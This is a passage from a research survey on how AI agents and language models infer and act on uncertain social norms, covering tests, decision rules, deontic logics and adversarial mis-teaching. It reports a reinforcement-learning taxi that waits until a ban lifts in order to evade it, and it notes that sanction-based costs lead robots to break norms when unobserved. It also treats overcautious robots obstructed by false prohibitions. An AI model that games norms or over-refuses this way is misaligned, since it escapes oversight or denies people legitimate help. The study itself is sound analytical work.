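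Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns. Jacniacki and Bilski measured how often a model backed down after a sanction, for instance by apologising or changing its tone. They also checked whether a model that had seen more examples of the norm before its first violation went on to commit fewer. A negative correlation means that it did:

| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation between examples and later violations |
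|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

The models backed down after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking parodies, which suggests they sometimes missed the point of the mockery. The comparison is rough because the reactions matched the intended type in only about 72% of chats with a violation.

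Neither measure shows that a model has identified the norm. A polite model may apologise without having identified its mistake. The correlations for the top two models are clearly below zero, but the number of examples was not randomly assigned. If a norm happens to suit a model's default behaviour, the model will probably see more examples before first breaking it and also break it less often afterwards.

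The models' habits clearly affected the results. Jacniacki and Bilski included pairs of opposite norms, and the models complied 99% of the time when a group used first names and other informal address, but 64% of the time when it expected formal address. The models also did better in groups that wanted long answers than in groups that wanted short ones. A test with only groups that preferred informal address and long answers would have made the models look much better at inferring norms than they are.

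Wynn and colleagues used a sanction that reveals even less. Their newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, tried to answer difficult exam questions by discussing them with two other models. The other models shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that could only review past discussions mostly failed to follow the 48 norms, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet.

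The language model did better when a second model edited its messages to fit the norm. Of the several editor designs tested, the most successful rewrote each message to resemble the other members' messages, without working out a rule, and complied about 61% of the time. Designs that first described the norm did worse on average. Norms that required inserting a symbol were fairly easy to follow, but compliance was only 17% for norms that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice. One version opened its messages with the required word 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix" but 2% of the time when it was "zorbax", although the rule was otherwise identical.

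Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members personal habits that the group did not enforce. The editors copied these too, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that took up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. The editors kept copying, unlike children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has drawbacks. The accuracy and compliance of Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models used for editing, both fell by more than half. Editors could have avoided copying the habits by comparing members, because the group still welcomed members who lacked a given habit.

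GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had learned perfectly and gave all the customers an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it wrongly inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses, and missed the ban on a door. The two results are compatible because GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model, the red crosses showed which acts mattered, and the test used only norms it had already learned.

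### What the simulations leave out

Only NormGym included the strongest models in these tests, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. The scores may therefore understate what the newest models can do, particularly on the logic problems, where every model tested dates from 2024.

NormGym is easier than a real community in several ways. Sanctions immediately follow every violation, never follow an innocent act, and are visible to everyone. Only one norm applies at a time, so the newcomer has no conflicts to resolve, and that norm never changes. A model that makes little use of clear evidence from others is unlikely to do better when the evidence is ambiguous.

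A planning program moves each customer towards its goal, and the customer either ignores the norm completely or never breaks it. No customer makes an exception for a newcomer or disagrees about what the norm requires. The customers also have no personal preferences that could be mistaken for norms, except in the test with added habits. The members of the group chats behave more like people, but they are language models following instructions about one norm, and they broke it in only 2.1% of chats.

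NormGym is harder in other ways. Most of a real library's norms are familiar, so a model could rely on what it has read and would have to discover only the local ones. The model's success rate on 50 arbitrary norms therefore doesn't estimate how often it would behave acceptably in a library. The newcomer in NormGym also can't ask anyone what the rule is, whereas the robot Pepper could.

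## Acting on norms that are uncertain

After watching a library for a week, a learner has a list of norms, each with a probability or an interval, and still has to decide what to do. Suppose a robot could take a shortcut through a side room, which would be worth 2 units to the people the robot serves. There is a 0.3 probability that the room is off limits, in which case entering it would do 10 units of harm.

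The robot could obey every norm whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold and ignore the rest. It could sample a set of norms according to their probabilities, obey that set for a while, and then sample again. Or it could compare the gain from an action with the expected harm, which is the probability that the action violates a norm times the harm of the violation.

| Rule | What the robot does | Average result per trip |
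|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | ignores the ban and enters | 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1 |
| Sampling | enters 70% of the time | 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 |
| Expected cost | stays out | 0 |

The third robot stays out because the expected harm of entering is 3 and the gain is 2. It would enter if the probability of the ban were below 2/10, or 0.2. Weighing expected harm against gain therefore means using a probability threshold that depends on the stakes. If entering a forbidden room did only 3 units of harm, the threshold would be 0.67, and the robot could enter even if it thought the ban probably existed.

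A fixed threshold requires no estimates of harm, and a librarian who can see which norms the robot has adopted can predict what it will do. But the robot applies the threshold to each norm separately, when what matters is whether any norm forbids the act. In the earlier example of an hour without phone calls, a ban on talking and a ban on calls each ended up with a probability of 0.47. A threshold of 0.5 would discard both, although the probability that at least one of them forbade a call was 0.85. A robot that sampled whole sets of norms would stay off the phone 85% of the time.

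For a single decision, sampling can never do better on average than the better of the two options. It mainly helps by making the robot occasionally test a norm it would otherwise always obey. The robot has to keep each sample long enough to finish the duties it contains. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents drew new norms every ten steps, so they often gave up on duties that took longer.

The expected-cost rule requires someone to choose the cost of a violation. If the designer sets it equal to the sanction the robot would receive, the robot will break norms whenever nobody is watching. The rule also allows a large enough gain to outweigh a norm, so even a robot that was certain the room was off limits would enter it for a gain of 11.

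### When the probability is an interval

Now suppose the learner's belief interval for the ban is [0.1, 0.5]. The expected cost of entering is then between 1 and 5, so entering could be anywhere from 1 unit better to 3 units worse than staying out. A robot that uses the lower end of the interval enters, and one that uses the upper end stays out.

A designer can also choose a point in between by giving the upper end a weight of α and the lower end a weight of 1 − α. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.4α, so the robot would enter only if α is above 0.25, which puts the probability above the break-even point of 0.2.

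The interval [0.28, 0.32] has the same centre, but staying out is the better choice at every value in it, so the robot's degree of caution makes no difference. When an interval includes the break-even point, more evidence could change the decision, so the robot has good reason to look for more before acting.

### Two logics for acting under uncertainty

Two logics from 2026 deal with agents that have imperfect information. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic is doxastic, meaning it has an operator for what an agent believes. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the action that minimizes the total weight of violations in the worst case its beliefs allow.

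In one example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car, and there may be a cyclist to the car's right. A norm with weight 1 requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles, and a norm with weight 2 forbids it from moving right if a cyclist is there.

| | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |

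The car stays in its lane, which is the wrong choice if there is no cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging the cases because the cases may not be equally likely. But given the probability of a cyclist, the car would move over whenever that probability was below one half, whereas the worst-case rule keeps the car in its lane even if the probability is one in a thousand.

Writing the norms in terms of beliefs can make the agent's choice agree with the best choice. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. The car no longer violates a norm by staying in its lane, but the outcome is no better, because the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind it.

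The language can also represent an agent's uncertainty about whether a norm exists. In the robot's case, we can treat taking the shortcut as a duty with weight 2 and the possible ban as a prohibition with weight 10. The worst case is then a violation of weight 10 if the robot enters and 2 if it stays out, so a robot that minimises the worst case stays out no matter how unlikely the ban is.

For some problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that a program can translate the choice into weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem with good solvers, in polynomial time. They have not yet implemented the translation. It requires the agent to either believe or disbelieve each norm, except those it controls, so a learner would first have to settle its doubts about norms another way, such as with a threshold.

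Cignarale's deontic action model logic compares expected values instead of worst cases. He applies it to a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners and blocking the wrong one saves none, so blocking either saves five on average. If the rescuers block neither, nine survive. They therefore ought to block neither, even though they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

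The logic treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. A designer could still give a likelier case more weight by listing it several times. To give the ban a 30% chance, the robot needs ten worlds, three of which contain the ban. Values in this logic are natural numbers, so let staying out be worth 8. Entering is worth 10 in seven worlds and 0 in three, an average of 7, so the robot ought to stay out. If only one world in a thousand contained the ban, entering would average 9.99 and the robot ought to go in, whereas under the worst-case rule it ought still to stay out.

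### Norms as a check on plans

To influence what an agent does, its norms have to become part of how it plans or learns. Olson and colleagues make them a precondition of each plan. Their chat program, SocialBot, has a library of plans, a record of what each user has said they like and permit, and background knowledge about how concepts are related. When Jan asks what Karli likes, the program goes through four steps:

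1. Translate the question into a formal query and collect the facts of the conversation.
2. Look up what Karli likes. If there is nothing on record, reply "I don't know."
3. Check whether Karli permits sharing this preference with Jan. If the program can't prove that she does, reply "Sorry I can't say."
4. Otherwise, answer the question.

The program passed its tests, but the design has weaknesses that the tests did not cover. Its two refusals are worded differently, so Jan can infer from "I can't say" that Karli has a preference on record. This is harmless if the preference is about juice, but the same reply about medical records would reveal that a record exists. Using the same words for both refusals would fix this.

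The check also depends on the background knowledge. Suppose Karli allows the program to share her personal information but not her medical records. If the background knowledge doesn't include the fact that prescriptions are medical records, the program will share her prescriptions. Each norm is either stored or not, so a learner would have to decide which uncertain norms to store before the check could use them.

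### A taxi with two advisors

Alcaraz builds norms into a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns a policy by trial and error. He calls the system π-NoCCHIO, after Pinocchio, whose companion Jiminy Cricket advises him on right and wrong. In the running example, the agent is a taxi, and its advisors are programs that represent a taxi company and the police. The designer supplies the norms, the arguments each advisor can use and a ranking of the advisors. Training repeats these steps:

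1. After each action, extract facts from the situation, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "in the city".
2. Collect the arguments that these facts allow each advisor to make about a norm.
3. Accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject those that the accepted arguments attack, and repeat with what is left. If two arguments attack each other, the ranking of the advisors can decide between them.
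4. If the norm survives and the taxi has not complied with it, send the taxi a violation signal of −1, separate from its reward.
5. Update two estimates for the action: how much reward will follow, and how many violations.

For example, the taxi must not stop on the road. The company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police reply that there is a parking spot nearby. This defeats the company's argument, so the ban applies. Alcaraz gives the following estimates for a trained taxi whose customer is waiting by the road:

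| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward, so it drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. If each violation instead reduced the reward by 10 points, the taxi would stop on the road. The penalty would have to be above 40 to prevent this. Alcaraz keeps the estimates of violations and reward separate because a high enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty if rewards have no upper limit.

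This strict priority works badly when norms are uncertain. If the advisors reported probabilities, a 1% chance of a violation would outweigh any reward. Alcaraz also offers a version with a margin of tolerance. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict version picks the first action, and the version with a margin of 0.3 picks the second. The margin applies to the expected number of violations, not to the probability of any one norm, so ten possible violations with a probability of 0.05 each count the same as one with a probability of 0.5.

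Alcaraz tested the system on a taxi in a simulated town of 100 squares, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. It was not allowed to stop on the road during the morning, and it lost the other two points because it couldn't tell when the morning was about to end.

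In a second version, the taxi lost no points by waiting before it picked up a passenger. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation by waiting until the evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as running late and the ban on speeding was lifted. This is the norm avoidance that Alcaraz warns about, and a count of violations would not reveal it. In a third test, a taxi with a margin of one violation took a shortcut across the pavement.

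These results show that the method can work on a small map with three known norms and a few arguments, but not how well it would work if the taxi had to infer the norms. The taxi also learns by committing violations, so it needs a realistic simulator to train in.

### Mistakes that correct themselves and mistakes that do not

An agent that fails to learn a real prohibition will probably break it, and someone may then object. But if the agent wrongly believes an act is prohibited, it will avoid the act and never discover that nobody would have objected.

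Suppose people sanction 80% of violations, and a single sanction is enough to convince the robot that a ban is real. If the side room really is off limits and the robot ignores the ban, it will enter 1.25 times on average before someone objects. Those entries do 12.5 units of harm and gain 2.5, so the net harm is 10 units. If the ban is false and the robot obeys it, the robot loses only 2 units per trip. After five trips, however, that loss equals the net harm from ignoring a real ban, and the robot still has no evidence that the ban is false.

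Caution makes more sense where people tend not to voice their disapproval. If they sanctioned only 5% of violations, the robot would break a real ban 20 times on average before anyone objected, with a net harm of 160.

A robot could discover that a ban is false by watching other people enter the room without being sanctioned, but the language models tested in NormGym made little use of such evidence. The robot could also test the ban itself by sampling whether to follow it, based on its confidence that the ban is real. If it were 95% sure, it would ignore the ban one time in twenty. With the figures from the earlier room example, one unsanctioned entry would lower its confidence to 79%, and a second to 44%. But if the ban is real, each entry violates it. That risk may be acceptable for finding out which door visitors can use, but not for finding out whether the robot may share someone's medical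 records.

If a test counts only violations, false prohibitions are easy to overlook, because a robot that never leaves its charging station gets a perfect score. The test should also measure how many permitted and useful acts the agent avoids.

### When to ask, and when to ask again

Asking someone can correct both kinds of mistake without a violation. At a probability of 0.3 that entry is forbidden, the robot would otherwise stay out of the room and gain nothing. If it asks someone who is sure to know, it has a 0.7 chance of learning that it may enter and gaining 2, so the question is worth 1.4 units. If the person gives the right answer only 90% of the time, the question is worth about 1.0. The robot should ask whenever the question is worth more than the harm of interrupting someone.

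| Probability of the ban | What the robot would do without asking | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | enter | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | either | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | stay out | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | stay out | 0.1 |

The question is most valuable when the robot's probability that the ban exists is at the break-even point, not when it is at 0.5, where the robot is least sure. A robot that always asked about the norm it was least sure of would therefore waste some of its questions. These figures are for a single trip. If the robot expected to pass the room a hundred times, even an answer about a ban it was 95% sure of would be worth 10 units.

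Sometimes a person who knows a relevant fact ought to share it before someone else acts. In another of Cignarale's examples, a patient can take one of two drugs. The first nearly always works unless the patient has an allergy that makes it useless, and the second works 40% of the time with or without the allergy. Alice, who chooses the drug, doesn't know that the patient has the allergy, but her colleague Bethany does. For Alice, the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second a value of 40, so she ought to give the first. If she knew about the allergy, the first drug would have a value of 0, and she ought to give the second. Bethany therefore ought to tell her. A librarian who sees a robot about to enter a forbidden room is in a similar position, but the robot can't rely on a librarian being there.

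Answers also go out of date. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of a ban and thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the library will lift it. If the robot loses 0.5 units by asking, asking again becomes worthwhile, even for one trip, when its confidence falls below 75%, which happens in the third year. A robot that never asked would keep obeying for almost fifteen years, until its confidence fell below 20%.

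An agent that learns of a change must also be able to act on it. SocialBot applies a new norm as soon as a user states it. Alcaraz's taxi can adapt when someone switches an existing norm on or off, which it learned to do in a test where the speed limit sometimes applied despite an exception. But it can't take on a new norm after training, because it has never learned what that norm requires. If a community's norms change often, it is better to keep them in a list that the agent consults than to train them into its policy.

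### Whether an agent ought to follow what it has learned

All these calculations assume that breaking a community's norm is bad. One objection, usually traced to David Hume, is that facts about what people do or approve of do not by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. A learner could be certain that a community forbids something and still have no good reason to comply.

There is often a good reason to follow a norm that others follow. People in a queue rely on one another to wait their turn, so pushing in is unfair to them. But this reasoning also assumes that one shouldn't treat people unfairly, which the learner did not get from watching the queue. Designers have three main ways of dealing with this gap between what people do and what the agent should do.

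The most modest approach is to use learned norms only to predict and explain what people do. Olson's theory of what a population believes treats them this way. The second approach is to give the agent moral axioms, fixed principles that override anything it learns. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) adds moral prohibitions and rules of deontic inference to a norm learner. The third is human review, in which a person approves the norms before the agent acts on them.

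### A community with a harmful norm

Suppose the staff of a library believe they should not help visitors who speak a minority language, and rebuke colleagues who do. The robot observes consistent behaviour, sanctions and testimony, and correctly concludes that the norm exists, and better learning methods would only make it more certain of this.

A robot that used norms only to describe what the staff believe could report this norm to the library's managers without adopting it. But when one of these visitors asks for a book, the robot has to fetch it or refuse, and it can't decide which from that description alone. It needs some other norm to act on, so using norms only descriptively just postpones the problem.

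An axiom against harming people would stop the robot from hitting a visitor, but whether it covers refusing to fetch a book depends on what the robot counts as harm. An axiom requiring equal treatment would cover the refusal, but might also rule out a reading room reserved for children. The designer has to foresee such cases, and people disagree about which axioms are right. This is a serious difficulty, but a robot without the axioms would not be neutral, because it would follow whatever the staff believed.

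The outcome of human review depends on who the reviewers are. A member of the library's staff might approve the norm. An outsider would probably reject it, but might also reject harmless customs. The reviewers should therefore include some of the people whom a norm disadvantages. Alcaraz's system has a similar limitation, because one advisor's arguments can defeat a norm that another supports, but a group without an advisor can't influence the result.

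### Deliberate mis-teaching

Some people may teach an agent false norms on purpose. Moral axioms offer good protection against false norms that require harmful actions. Olson and Forbus tested their learner with a questionnaire inspired by research on moral development. Its teachers told it the opposite of the correct moral answers, but it still judged the moral situations correctly and learned ordinary conventions. An attacker could try to bypass the axioms by teaching false facts instead, such as that a certain blow is a harmless greeting. If the agent believed this, it would no longer apply an axiom against harm to that blow.

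Axioms that only prohibit things offer little protection against false prohibitions. A ban on harming people, for example, does not contradict a false claim that nobody may use the lift. A cautious decision rule makes it easier to obstruct the robot with a false prohibition. A robot that starts with a probability of 0.05 that the side room is off limits will stay out once the probability passes 0.2. A single plausible visitor could provide enough evidence for this, since the evidence need only be about five times as probable if the ban exists as if it does not. If entering a forbidden room did 100 units of harm, the robot would stay out at any probability above 0.02. An attacker could therefore stop a very cautious robot from doing most of its work.

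Using norms only descriptively limits the damage, but the robot might still repeat a false rule to visitors who trust it. If the robot stored each norm separately with its source, a human reviewer could notice that twenty new prohibitions all came from one person on one afternoon. The reviewer could hardly find those prohibitions in a trained policy.

Alcaraz notes that letting a reviewer switch norms on and off makes his system more vulnerable to cyberattacks. He suggests protecting the most sensitive norms so that nobody can override them. These norms would work much like moral axioms, so a mistake in one would be hard to correct.

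A designer could reduce the reviewer's workload by sorting norms by how following them would affect other people. A robot can immediately follow a norm that requires it to use the left-hand door, because doing so would cause little harm even if the norm were false. It should wait for review before following a norm that requires it to hurt someone, reveal a secret or refuse help, however sure it is that the community holds that norm.
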